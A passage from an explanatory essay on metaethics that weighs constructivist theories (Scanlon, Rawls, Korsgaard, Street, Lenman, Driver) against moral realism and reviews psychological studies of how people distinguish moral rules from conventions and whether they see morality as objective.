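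This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, but reflection might lead people with different convictions to different procedures. Suikkanen replies that Scanlon's theory avoids relativism because the reasons it uses hold whatever people believe. But those reasons alone don't determine which procedure to use. A utilitarian could accept them all and add them up, instead of comparing the strongest individual objections, and the ninety free people would then outweigh the ten slaves.

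### An agreement nobody made

Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you a painting for $100 because I did not know its value, and on Tuesday I discover that it is valuable. You cannot demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that I would have agreed on Monday. Likewise, a rich man has not agreed to share his wealth just because he would have agreed to do so behind the veil of ignorance.

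Neither Rawls nor Scanlon needs to claim that anyone has agreed to anything. Rawls uses the veil of ignorance to work out which terms would be fair. On Scanlon's account, an owner must free his slaves because they could reasonably reject any principle that let him keep them. Keeping them is wrong even though he has broken no promise, and a hypothetical promise would not make it worse.

But if the agreement does not bind the owner, something else must. Dworkin thought Rawls's argument really rested on a right to equal concern and respect that people have as human beings, not because of any contract. Suikkanen gives a different answer on Scanlon's behalf: if we live by principles that others could not reasonably reject, we show them that we take their objections seriously, and we can stand by what we have done. Suikkanen thinks this kind of relationship is good for us and gives us strong reasons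 to follow the principles. An owner might say he does not want such a relationship with his slaves. Scanlon would reply that the owner still has reason to want it, and on Scanlon's view nobody constructed that reason either.

### What nobody constructs

A constructivist who answered all these objections would still have to explain what makes her own theory true. In *Could Morality Have a Source?*, Heathwood considers this question for theories like Scanlon's, which implies that if the right principles forbid an act, the act is wrong because they forbid it. This has the same form as the claim that if someone has promised to do something, she ought to do it because she promised. Since the claim about promises is plainly a moral one, Heathwood concludes that Scanlon's theory is also a moral claim.

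People under ideal conditions could not make constructivism true by accepting it, just as Cudworth's king could not create a duty to obey him by passing a law. So constructivists, like realists, accept at least one moral truth that they cannot trace to a source. Heathwood uses this point to defend realists against the complaint that their moral truths have no source.

A constructivist might borrow Schroeder's answer to Cudworth and say that her theory is an account of what wrongness is. Heathwood argues that this would still leave some moral truths without a source. In any case, nobody's endorsement would make the theory true. Its basic principle would therefore be mind-independent by Morton's test, which is whether the principle holds because somebody accepts it or would accept it. The constructivist concedes little if that principle is the only thing nobody constructs, because ideal endorsement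 could still settle everything else.

Rawls and Scanlon leave more than that unconstructed. Rawls's ban on slavery depends on the ideal of free and equal citizens, which is plainly a moral ideal. In 1993 he declined to say whether such ideals belong to an independent moral order, so a realist could accept his whole theory of justice and add that they do. Scanlon's theory depends on truths about reasons, and apparently also on the requirement to consider everyone's objections fairly. The truths about reasons may not be moral truths, but they serve much of the purpose that realists expect moral truths to serve.

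Copp's theory has moved furthest from endorsement. The 1995 version relied on a standard of rational choice, which also needed justifying. Copp thought the resulting regress was harmless but later avoided it by removing the choice. The correct code is now the one that would best enable a society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values. Copp says that "Voluntaristic choice does no work" in the original theory, so the change was smaller than it sounds. If the new principle is true, its truth does not seem to depend on whether anyone accepts it or would accept it. Copp calls the theory a form of moral realism, and it appears to qualify even on the strict definition.

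Constructivists can do without an independent moral standard only if they find constraints that rule out slavery without relying on a prior moral ideal. Korsgaard looks for these constraints in what a person must already accept to choose anything.

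## Standards drawn from agency or from valuing

Korsgaard describes a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will among his papers, properly made, that leaves everything to a worthless nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily destroy it. She would dislike herself for doing so, but she has read Hume, and thinks she disapproves of such acts only because they tend to damage the system of justice. Destroying this will would be secret and damage nothing, so she wonders whether her disapproval gives her any reason to leave it intact.

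The lawyer may decide that it doesn't, and that she should do whatever is most useful. But then she can ask why usefulness is a reason. Korsgaard thinks such questions end with what the lawyer has to accept in order to act for reasons at all. A moral standard found there would bind her whatever her society accepted, and it would not depend on moral facts outside her will.

### Korsgaard's argument

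The argument has six steps:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason. Once they ask, they need an answer before they can act.
2. To answer, a person needs a principle, and her principles express some description under which she values herself, such as "mother", "doctor" or "Catholic". Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*.
3. So anyone who acts for reasons must endorse at least one practical identity.
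4. A person needs practical identities because she is human, meaning an animal that reflects on its desires. If she treats them as sources of reasons, she must also value the humanity that makes her need them.
5. If she values her own humanity, she must value everyone else's.
6. So anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing every human being.

If this works, a slave owner is already committed to valuing his slaves' humanity, even if everyone around him accepts slavery.

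Realists can accept the first step, because a person who asks whether she has a reason might find one in facts that have nothing to do with her. Korsgaard disagrees with them about what a reason is. She holds that a desire gives us a reason if we can endorse it on reflection, and that there is no further fact for us to discover.

The second step makes reasons depend on how people see themselves. Korsgaard notes that people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", and she thinks we are obliged not to do what would threaten our identity. G. A. Cohen objected that much of what he thought wrong did not threaten his identity at all. In a passage quoted by the blogger Downing, Cohen imagines giving nothing to dying people far away and reflecting, "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish". He can see himself as selfish and still think he ought to give. Korsgaard could answer that he also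 has a better identity, which he often betrays. But in that case, people's feeling that their identity is at stake is a poor guide to their obligations.

Even if the first three steps succeed, they establish nothing about morality, as Korsgaard admits. She distinguishes the *categorical imperative*, which tells us to act only on principles we could will as laws, from the *moral law*, which tells us to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. An egoist can make a law of serving his own interests, and someone else can make a law of doing whatever he feels like. The moral content therefore has to come from the fourth and fifth steps.

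### From my projects to my humanity, and from mine to yours

Korsgaard takes the fourth step from Kant. We would not find things good if we had no desires, so we treat things as important because they are important to us. Kant concluded that we must take ourselves to be important.

Critics reply that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. An antidote has value only because there are poisonous snakes, but nobody has to value the snakes. Korsgaard might say that people are more than a condition, because they *give* things their value by choosing them. Yet a registrar can make two people married without being married herself. And a man who despises himself may still love his children and see good reason to feed them. It is hard to find a contradiction in his valuing their welfare but not his own capacity to value it.

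The fifth step has a similar gap. A man who cares for his mother because she is his mother can agree that other people have the same kind of reason to care for theirs, without caring for their mothers himself. Likewise, I can admit that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, without valuing yours myself. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone does not force me to share your reasons.

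Her solution is to deny that reasons are ever private. She compares them with the meanings of words, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be in principle impossible to share. If I call your name, you cannot hear it as mere noise. If you walk on, you are ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. Or suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and think your tormentor obliged to stop. If he would be obliged to stop just because you are a person, you are obliged to stop because the stranger is also a person.

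The comparison with language shows that we can hardly avoid understanding other people's reasons, but not that we must accept them. I understand an advertisement as soon as I read it, but the company's wish to sell me a car is no reason for me to buy one. A torturer has to understand his victim's screams to enjoy them. The stranger's question is more persuasive, because most of us think that our tormentors would be doing wrong. But it won't persuade somebody who thinks that the strong may do as they like, even when he is the weaker one.

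Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, avoids this step by starting with many people instead of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks people who have to reason together must rely on principles that all of them could follow. They could not all adopt principles of coercion or deception, because these destroy or undermine some people's ability to act. But a gang can also reason together, and its members may care only whether the rest of the gang can follow their reasons.

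### The loyal Mafioso

Cohen imagined an idealised Mafioso who does not believe in keeping promises or relieving suffering for its own sake, but lives by a code of strength and honour. When he has to do something hideous and is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because failing would destroy his idea of who he is. He reflects on his desires and resists some, and he endorses an identity that gives him reasons. Korsgaard's first three steps all fit him, and they seem to imply that he is obliged to commit murder.

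Korsgaard replied that he has not reflected enough. If he asked why his honour matters, he would discover that it matters only because his humanity does, and that this commits him to valuing other people's humanity and giving up crime. *Deep Reflection*, a defence of her view, argues that Cohen and Velleman both overlook how much immoral action results from inadequate reflection.

Another of Korsgaard's arguments may help here. Some philosophers say that people need ties to a particular community for their lives to have meaning. Korsgaard notes that this is a plea on behalf of all human beings, so anyone who makes it is no longer appealing only to the ties of one community. If the Mafioso defends his code by saying that a man needs something to be loyal to, we can ask him about the needs of the men he kills. But he can instead say that the family comes first because it is his family. Korsgaard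 needs the fourth and fifth steps to show that he has stopped thinking too soon.

Korsgaard also granted that, until the Mafioso gives up his role, his obligations to the family are in a sense real. Kevin, the pimp discussed earlier, thought that the rules of the game required him to beat Lois. If those rules were part of how he valued himself, Korsgaard's theory seems to give him an obligation to beat her. He would also have a more fundamental obligation not to, but Korsgaard does not claim that the more fundamental obligation always overrides the other. This part of the theory resembles conventionalism for a single person, since Kevin's actual endorsement would be enough to bind him.

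### Constitutivism and the shmagent

If a builder asks why his house should keep out the rain, we can tell him that otherwise he isn't building a house. *Constitutivists* hope to answer "Why be moral?" in the same way, by finding standards that are part of being an agent. According to Korsgaard, agents make things happen by their own choice. To make things happen, they must take the means to their ends, and to act by their own choice, they must follow principles that they could will as universal laws. She thinks this also deals with the objection about conditions of value. If the principles bind us because we cannot act without them, we do not need to trace the value of one thing back to the value of another.

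In 2006 Enoch asked why anyone should care about being an agent. He invented the *shmagent*, who lacks whatever is essential to agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that his movements do not count as actions, he can say "So what?" Likewise, if we tell a man who enjoys arranging chess pieces in pretty patterns that his king may not go there, he can agree that he is no longer playing chess and carry on. The shmagent may have some independent reason to be an agent, but then constitutivism has not explained that reason.

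The usual reply is that people can quit a chess game but cannot quit agency. They stop acting when they fall asleep, but even choosing suicide is an exercise of agency. Velleman, who thinks agents necessarily aim to make sense of what they do, adds that nobody can challenge agency from outside it. A person who asks for a reason to have this aim is already reasoning about what to do, and so, on Velleman's view, already has it.

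Enoch answers in *Shmagency Revisited*, a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), edited by Michael Brady. He calls himself a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is unjustified, but the national anthem moves him and he cares how his country does in the Davis Cup, though he has tried to stop. Telling him that he cares and can't help it does not answer his question of whether he should.

Enoch also denies that it matters whether a shmagent could state the challenge. Suppose a philosopher argues in a journal paper that philosophers should write only books. She is not following her own advice, but her argument may still be good, and philosophers who write papers need an answer to it. Similarly, agents can ask whether their own agency gives them reasons, even if no shmagent could raise the question.

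Velleman's last defence is that "Why should I care about making sense of myself?" is incomplete unless it assumes some aim, just as "How can I play well?" is incomplete until we know which game the speaker means. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch replies that the first question sounds complete, and that it would take a very successful theory to convince us otherwise. He doubts that Velleman's theory has enough advantages to do that. A realist could accept all its explanations of human action and add that we have a reason to care about self-understanding.

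Enoch seems right that even if everyone does something and nobody can stop, it doesn't follow that everyone should do it. But every theory of reasons has to stop justifying somewhere, and the grudging patriot could also ask a realist why he should care about mind-independent moral facts. An aim we cannot give up may be no worse a stopping point than a mind-independent fact. So the objection weakens constitutivism less than it weakens the hope that constitutivism would leave the sceptic nothing to ask.

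Korsgaard faces a further difficulty because she wants to derive morality from the aims of agency. The more a philosopher includes in agency, the harder it is to believe that every agent meets all its requirements. If agency requires valuing everyone's humanity, the Mafioso does not act when he plans a robbery, which is not credible. If it requires only taking the means to one's ends, he is a very good agent, but nothing follows about how he should treat his victims. Korsgaard could say that he is a defective agent, as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. But people put up with leaking roofs, and he may prefer this defect to betraying his friends.

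### Street's version

Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons come from the standpoint of a person who values things. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she argues that this practical standpoint, rather than a hypothetical procedure, defines constructivism. But she denies that valuing as such commits anyone to morality. According to her *Humean constructivism*, what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values and the non-moral facts.

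Street explains what "follows" means by asking what it takes to value something at all. In Korsgaard's example, someone who saw no reason to leave for the station would not really value catching the noon train. This is also a claim about what an activity requires, but it is more modest than Korsgaard's claim about humanity and much easier to believe.

People can still be badly wrong about their reasons, as Mitchell (2023) explains in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. A man who values his health may think that smoking is harmless, and a slave owner may never have noticed that slavery conflicts with his belief that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth. Each has a reason to change that he does not recognise, and that reason does not depend on his society's endorsement.

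Values can also conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when someone makes conflicting judgments about what to do, Street's theory implausibly implies that he has no reason to choose any of the options. On her theory, Alexander Hamilton, who valued both his honour and his duties to his family, might have had no reason either to fight Burr or to refuse. Street could say that one of these values was more central to Hamilton, but it is not obvious that one value will always be more central than the other.

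### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose values are perfectly coherent and who wants above all to make other people suffer. Suppose he is deciding whether to torture a prisoner. Someone in his position might falsely believe that the prisoner is conscious. He might value friendship, and his friends might be appalled. Or he might think that he would be wronged if somebody tortured him, without being able to say what makes his own case different. The real Caligula probably made mistakes of this kind, but Gibbard's character makes none. He knows exactly what the prisoner will feel, and none of his values count against causing it. On Street's theory, he has reason to torture the prisoner and no reason not to.

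Street accepts this conclusion. On this theory, no one else has to put up with Caligula. The prisoner has reason to escape, and nearly everyone has reason to help him and to lock Caligula up. We can also call Caligula's actions wrong, if "wrong" means that they violate standards we accept. But he is then like Foot's departing club member, who "should" obey a rule he may have no reason to obey. In the terms used earlier, the ban on torture would be an authoritative requirement for most of us and only a formal one for Caligula.

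The same goes for less terrible rules. Testini's contemptuous tourist is excused from taking off his shoes if none of his other values gives him a reason to spare the worshippers' feelings.

Street explains reasons without an independent *moral* standard. Her principle is that people have reason to do what follows from their values. The truth of this principle presumably doesn't depend on anyone accepting it, but it is a claim about what reasons are, and it doesn't condemn or permit anything until we add someone's values. Street's account therefore doesn't need Rawls's ideal of free and equal citizens, but it also can't show that everyone, whatever their values, has reason to reject slavery.

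One of Street's replies to people who find this intolerable is to ask us to imagine such eccentrics in detail. Parfit described a man who does not mind the prospect of agony as long as it will come on a Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that, on one version Street considers, the man's preferences change at midnight and he then regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for Tuesday. His earlier and later selves are practically at war. Once we know this, he looks less like an ordinary person making a mistake and more like a very strange kind of creature. Something similar may be true of Caligula. When we insist that Caligula must be making a mistake, we may be thinking of human torturers, who usually have other values that condemn what they do.

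A comment on the blog exapologist (2013) describes another reply, which is to set aside our intuitions about specifically *moral* reasons, because moral reasons may differ from what a person has reason to do overall. This difference would explain why it sounds wrong to say that Caligula has a *moral* reason to torture. Street also uses the example against realists. She argues that if there were moral truths independent of everyone's values, we might be as blind to them as Caligula seems to us to be. *Moral Lottery* (2011) objects that this argument treats each possible set of values as about equally likely to be the true one, which we have no reason to do.

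For those of us who do care about other people, Street compares morality with love. A woman might never have met her husband, and would then have loved somebody else or nobody. Knowing this does not make her love him any less. The philosopher Michael Bratman replied that love's power to move us is different from its authority. The comparison helps explain why people who see their moral values as accidents may go on acting on them, but not why they would be wrong to stop. On Street's theory, they would not be wrong to stop if they no longer cared and nothing else they valued required morality.

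### Attempts to restore a shared standard

In 2016 Street suggested that ethics could be objective after all if every agent faced the same problem and ethics were the best or only solution to it. The problem she proposes is loss, since anyone who values something can lose it, including Caligula. Her solution, which draws on Buddhism, is to identify with a "standpoint of pure awareness", which belongs to no particular person and has nothing to lose. Someone who does this no longer treats her own point of view as special, and Street thinks the result is an ethics of compassion.

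Caligula would then have a reason to change, whether or not he knew it. But he might prefer a life of exciting attachments, with some grief, to one in which he identifies with nobody in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related worry that such an impersonal standpoint would alienate people from their own lives. Street's proposal also does not use the concepts of right, wrong and obligation. If it succeeds, it gives everyone a reason to be compassionate, but it does not establish that a person who pushes into a queue has broken an obligation to the people behind him.

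Mitchell also draws on meditation and suggests counting only the values people hold during "peak experiences", such as the love for all conscious creatures that someone might feel at sunrise on Kilimanjaro. But during a peak experience, Caligula might love only cruelty. To exclude such an experience, we need the kind of justification that Enoch demanded from philosophers who appeal to ideal conditions.

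James Lenman (2012, 2024) tries to rule out torture for fun by moving deliberation from the individual to an imagined community, whose members work out together, over time, what they can justify to one another as free and equal people. To take part, each member has to unify their own commitments enough to stand by tomorrow what they say today. Caligula may already have done this. On Lenman's view, he fails politically, by abandoning the shared deliberation, and his reflection need not be flawed.

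Lenman, an expressivist, thinks that in defending freedom and equality we express and refine our own attitudes. He does not claim to derive these ideals from agency. His view gives a community a standard for criticising its existing rules, since its members can find that they cannot justify a queue ordered by caste to the people at the back. But Caligula can ask why he should join, and Lenman can answer only from the outlook that Caligula rejects. A society that excluded its slaves from the discussion could likewise ask why it should include them, unless the ideal of equality already applied to it.

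Julia Driver (2017) looks for the standard in human sociability. Most people want to live with others, which puts pressure on them to judge by general rules and not only from their own point of view. They can then notice when they fall short of those rules and correct themselves. Driver therefore holds that some reasons apply to all social beings, though a rational being need not be social. These reasons would apply to any Caligula who shared our social nature, but perhaps not to one who wanted no company other than that of his victims.

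Critics complain that Driver's idea of human nature is too vague, and that sympathy may be too weak to tie people securely to morality. Feeling pressure to follow a general rule is also different from having a reason to follow it. Korsgaard's lawyer feels this pressure because her sympathy with the public makes her disapprove of destroying wills, even though destroying this one would harm only a nephew. Driver can explain the lawyer's unease, but the lawyer wants to know whether it is a reason not to destroy the will.

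## How people tell moral rules from conventions

Philosophers often support their theories of morality by appealing to what ordinary people think. The realists David Brink and David McNaughton argue that people experience morality as independent of their own opinions, and that this gives us some reason to believe that it is. Kalde (2019), in *Against Moral Mind-Independence*, points out that many people also talk like relativists, and argues that this favours constructivism. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, complain that philosophers have based such claims on very little evidence, often just introspection or the opinions of their students, and psychologists have tried to gather better evidence.

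### Turiel's question

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed an interview to find out whether children distinguish moral rules from conventions. The interviewer describes a child who hits another child, and asks whether this is wrong and how bad it is. She then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be all right in another country, and why. She asks the same questions about a child who wears pyjamas to school.

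Children usually say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, because it hurts, but that wearing pyjamas would then be fine. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) report that psychologists have found much the same pattern in adults and in children as young as three and a half, in places as different as Nigeria, the Virgin Islands and Hong Kong.

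Turiel's followers concluded that people everywhere recognise two kinds of rule. People think moral rules, which protect others from harm and injustice, apply everywhere and do not depend on anyone's authority. They see conventions as less serious, often local, and open to change by whoever is in charge.

But some people treat a rule as moral in this sense even when breaking it hurts nobody. Jonathan Haidt and others found that poorer people in Brazil and the United States condemned washing a toilet with the national flag, even in private. Children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly "moral" answers about calling a teacher by his first name, as did American children about disgusting table manners. Defenders of Turiel can reply that these people may see harm where the researchers saw none. Royzman and colleagues (2011) cite evidence that people who moralise spitting at the dinner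 table tend to do so because they think it harms someone.

A child can give all the "moral" answers about hitting without believing in a mind-independent standard. She says that the teacher cannot make hitting all right, but she may think that her parents or God could. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States judged that several religious rules did not depend on authority, but they could consistently have added that the rules came from God.

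### Whipping, spanking and military training

Nearly all the harmful acts in these interviews were things that small children do to one another, such as pulling hair. Researchers used such examples even with imprisoned murderers. Kelly and colleagues asked 1,635 adults, recruited online and mostly in the United States, about other kinds of harm. Each person read a short story, said whether the action in it was OK, and rated how bad it was. The researchers then changed the story and asked again.

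In one story, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty. Many people said this was OK if it happened three hundred years ago, when whipping was common and legal, but not if it happened in 2004. In other stories, the researchers varied whether someone in authority had forbidden the act.

| Act | Said it was OK when not forbidden | Said it was OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
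| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

If people thought that rules against harm never depend on authority, the two columns would be about the same, but they differ a great deal for commandos and spanking. Still, more than three-quarters of people condemned whipping, abusing prisoners and pulling hair even when nobody had forbidden it. Time and place also made little difference to how people judged slavery, which 11 per cent called OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent in the American South. About nine in ten people condemned it in each case, though Kelly and colleagues call the difference dramatic.

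*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* objects that the sailor, the pupil and the prisoners have broken rules and are harmed as punishment. Rules about punishment plausibly depend on authority in a way that rules about harming innocent people do not. For example, a court may fine a thief, but a passer-by may not. The objection doesn't apply to the commandos, who have done nothing wrong.

The commandos may still be a special case. Suppose someone believes that soldiers should suffer only the rough treatment they accepted when they volunteered. She might approve of the abuse when the army's rules allow it and condemn it when they don't, without changing her principle, because the rules affect what the soldiers accepted. So these answers show that people's verdicts about harm often depend on what an authority has said, but not that people think the authority created the principle behind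 the verdict.

### Southwood's proposal

Turiel's followers distinguish moral from conventional judgements partly by their content, since they think moral judgements concern harm, rights and justice. In a 2011 article, Nicholas Southwood proposed that the judgements differ in their grounds instead. On his account, a conventional judgement rests at least partly on the belief that people have a certain practice, and a moral judgement does not.

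On this proposal, two people can accept the same rule, one as a moral rule and the other as a convention. For example, two visitors to a country where nobody eats beef might both think that they ought not to eat it, one because she thinks it is wrong to kill cows and the other because the people around her don't eat it. Only the second would change her mind if she found that she had misunderstood the local custom. A rule against spitting at the table can likewise be moral for someone who thinks that spitting is vile wherever it happens.

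Driving is a harder case, because a driver thinks she ought to keep left because other people do, yet most of us would say she does something morally wrong if she keeps right and kills someone. Southwood could answer, as a deflationist would, that the basic ground of the driver's judgement is the danger. A judgement about the bus queue could then be conventional or moral. A passenger who says "that's not how we do it here" makes a conventional judgement, and one who says "these people held back and you took advantage" may be making a moral one, though many passengers probably think both.

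Turiel's question about the teacher is a rough test of these grounds. If a child thinks wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only because the school has a rule against it, she should change her mind when the school drops the rule. But the test can mislead when changing the rules also changes something else that matters, as it does with the soldiers.

### Children and the puppet

Children object to breaches of convention long before they can explain what a convention is. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds in an experiment that Lovett uses against Valentini. An adult called pushing a block with a bat "daxing". The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into a gutter, but treated this as a mistake. After the child had a turn, a puppet said he was going to dax but tipped the board instead.

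When Max made a mistake, the three-year-olds often corrected him with protests such as "It does not go like this!" They rarely did so if the adult had presented pushing and tipping as equally good and had called neither one daxing. The two-year-olds also protested more when Max made a mistake, but they tended to give instructions like "Take the stick!" without mentioning how the game should go.

In a further experiment, three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and then Max used the blocks to build something. Children objected if he had said he was joining the game, but much less often if he had said he would rather build. They seem to have treated the game's rules as adults treat the rules of chess, as binding only on the people playing.

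The adult showed the children the game and told them which move was right, although Lovett thinks they picked up the rule without any teaching. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested children without such teaching in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. Some of their 64 three-year-olds only saw a stranger at another table, who never looked at or spoke to them. When the stranger handled the objects as if he knew what they were for, 14 of 16 children later objected at least once when Max did something different, compared with 8 of 16 when the stranger seemed to be making it up. Results were much the same when the adult addressed the child directly. So Lovett's claim has some support, though from a different experiment.

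In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) question how much these protests tell us about children's understanding of norms. Even if the children did think Max had broken a rule, psychologists had invented that rule for the experiment. So a strong feeling that there is a right way to do something is poor evidence that the rule holds regardless of what people accept.

### Asking whether morality is objective

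Goodwin and Darley (2008) studied people's views about objectivity more directly in *The psychology of meta-ethics*. They gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and asked whether each was true, false or an opinion. For each student, they then picked five statements on which the student had a firm view, said that somebody else disagreed, and asked whether the other person was surely mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was mistaken.

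The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 (least objective) to 3 (most objective). Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical statements 2.56, conventions 2.00 and matters of taste 1.34. In a second experiment, with 71 undergraduates and five seminary students, they asked whether there could be a correct answer instead of whether the statement was true. Ethical statements then scored 2.60, close to the 2.70 for factual ones. In both experiments, people who based their ethics on God gave more objectivist answers.

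The averages hide large differences between moral issues. In the first experiment, 61 per cent called it true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. Only 2 per cent called a statement permitting abortion true, although students on average leaned towards agreeing with it. They agreed strongly that giving anonymously to charity is good, yet 64 per cent called this an opinion. Jennifer Wright and others later let people decide which issues were moral. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) reports that most classed abortion as a moral issue but treated it as objective only 15 per cent of the time.

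Oddly, the students in Goodwin and Darley's study called statements about conventions true more often than ethical ones, by 55 per cent to 37 per cent, and 80 per cent called a statement about red lights true. They probably meant that the statement was correct given the rules of the road, since they can hardly have thought that the rule would hold if nobody accepted it.

Pölzler and Wright make a similar criticism. A relativist can call a moral claim true, meaning true by her society's standards. She can also say that someone in her society who disagrees is mistaken. So neither of the students' answers shows whether they are realists or relativists.

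Hagop Sarkissian and others asked participants about moral disagreements with people from a remote warrior tribe, or with aliens who care only about making pentagons. Participants gave more relativist answers than when the disagreement was with someone from their own culture. But Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, suspected that participants thought the aliens did not really understand the harmful act. When they changed the design, in part by varying the aliens' ability to understand the act, they found high rates of objectivism.

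### The revised questions

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), Pölzler and Wright first explained to participants the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about what morality is. They checked that participants had understood, and then offered them a wider choice of answers. In one task, participants could say that moral facts:

- hold whatever anyone thinks
- depend on God's will
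- depend on what most people in a culture think
- depend on what the individual thinks
- do not exist, so that all moral claims are mistaken
- do not exist, and moral claims only express feelings

Across all the tasks about morality in general, 87 per cent of answers were non-objectivist, as were 92 per cent of answers about particular moral statements. These figures count God's will as a non-objectivist answer. If we count it as objectivist, they fall to 77 and 88 per cent.

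Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that they may have inflated these figures by offering more non-objectivist answers than objectivist ones. Someone choosing at random among the six options above would give a non-objectivist answer five times out of six. The checks make it unlikely that most people were guessing, but the imbalance could still have led unsure participants to choose non-objectivist answers more often.

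None of the six options was about what people would accept if they were informed and impartial, so a participant who thought that slavery is wrong because nobody could reasonably accept being a slave would have had to choose something else. Goodwin and Darley's questions also don't distinguish her from someone who believes in a mind-independent standard, since both would say that a defender of slavery is mistaken. So these experiments are some evidence about whether people accept actual endorsement as the source of morality, but very little evidence about whether they prefer ideal endorsement to a mind-independent standard.

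People may also choose answers for social reasons. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) found in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that people regard relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, but objectivists as more serious about morality. They suggest that people call a moral claim objective partly to show that they will not tolerate disagreement about it. This would explain why people are more objectivist when they think most others agree with them. But telling participants that they would be evaluated by someone who agreed or disagreed with them did not change their answers.

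Philosophers are more inclined towards realism than Pölzler and Wright's participants. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question, about 21 per cent favoured constructivism. Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a kind of realism, so the 62 per cent may include some constructivists.

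### What popular opinion is evidence for

If everybody thought that torture would be wrong regardless of which rules people accepted, that would not prove them right. Realists should agree, because they think that opinion does not settle what is wrong. Relativists should agree too, because their view makes moral truth depend on the rules people accept, not on their theories about those rules.

Popular opinion might still affect who has the burden of proof. Brink calls objectivism our "metaethical starting point", which we should keep unless we find good reasons to give it up. Hopster agrees that a theory's defenders have more to explain if it implies that ordinary moral thought is badly mistaken. But the experiments suggest that people tend to be objectivists about some moral issues, such as robbery, and not about others, such as abortion. Anyone whose theory treats all moral claims alike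 has to explain this difference. Hopster thinks constructivists can explain it at least as well as realists, by saying that some moral judgements hold from every standpoint and others from fewer.

Kalde goes further and argues that realists must regard people who talk like relativists as deeply confused about morality. That seems too strong. People talked competently about water for centuries while holding false theories about what it was, and realists can say the same about wrongness. Realists can also doubt that everyone who calls abortion a matter of opinion is a relativist. Some may mean only that the question is difficult, or that the law should leave the decision to the woman.

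The strength of any presumption also depends on what causes people's opinions. Experimenters have made people more objectivist about a moral claim by telling them that more people agree with it, and a stronger desire to punish wrongdoers seems to have the same effect. Agreement might be some evidence that a question has an objective answer, but it is harder to see how a desire to punish could be.

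Popular opinion may be better evidence about what moral words mean. If people generally use "wrong" to mean "wrong whatever anyone accepts", a relativist who says they mean "wrong by our standards" has misunderstood them, though she could still propose that they change the meaning. Mackie thought ordinary moral claims are false because they presuppose objective values, which do not exist. If ordinary claims do not presuppose such values, his argument fails even if he is right that there are none.

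Pölzler and Wright suspect that people do not always use moral words in the same way. People may intend to report an objective fact when they call murder wrong, but not when they call smoking in public wrong. If so, philosophers who consult their intuitions only about murder or torture will be misled about how moral words are used. But people can use a word well without being able to say what it means, so their answers to questions about objectivity may be a poor guide to how they use "wrong".

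## Arguments for a mind-independent standard

A constructivist can agree that slavery was wrong in societies that accepted it, and that some reformers were right before anyone agreed with them. She can also accept the regress argument. To support moral realism, an argument has to count against theories based on ideal endorsement as well as those based on actual endorsement. David Enoch, Terence Cuneo and Timothy Williamson have offered arguments that might do this.

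### The spinach test

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch uses a joke borrowed from Korsgaard to test whether a subject is all about our own attitudes. A child who hates spinach says he is glad he hates it, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky.

Suppose a woman says she is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the sun goes round the earth, which is false. A man then says he is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery and racism, which are wrong. The woman's remark is sensible, and neither remark is funny.

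The child's only reason to avoid spinach is that he dislikes it. If he liked it he would lose that reason, but he goes on judging the imagined meal by his actual taste. The woman makes no such mistake, because the earth's orbit doesn't depend on her beliefs. Enoch thinks we treat slavery like the orbit. The argument runs:

1. If the wrongness of slavery depended on our attitudes, it would be silly to be glad that we don't accept slavery on the grounds that we would then be mistaken.
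2. It isn't silly.
3. So the wrongness of slavery doesn't depend on our attitudes.

A related test is to consider what would be true if our attitudes changed. Top hats are out of fashion, but they wouldn't be if we all wore them and thought they looked good. Smoking would cause cancer even if everyone thought it was harmless. Enoch thinks discrimination against women would likewise be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

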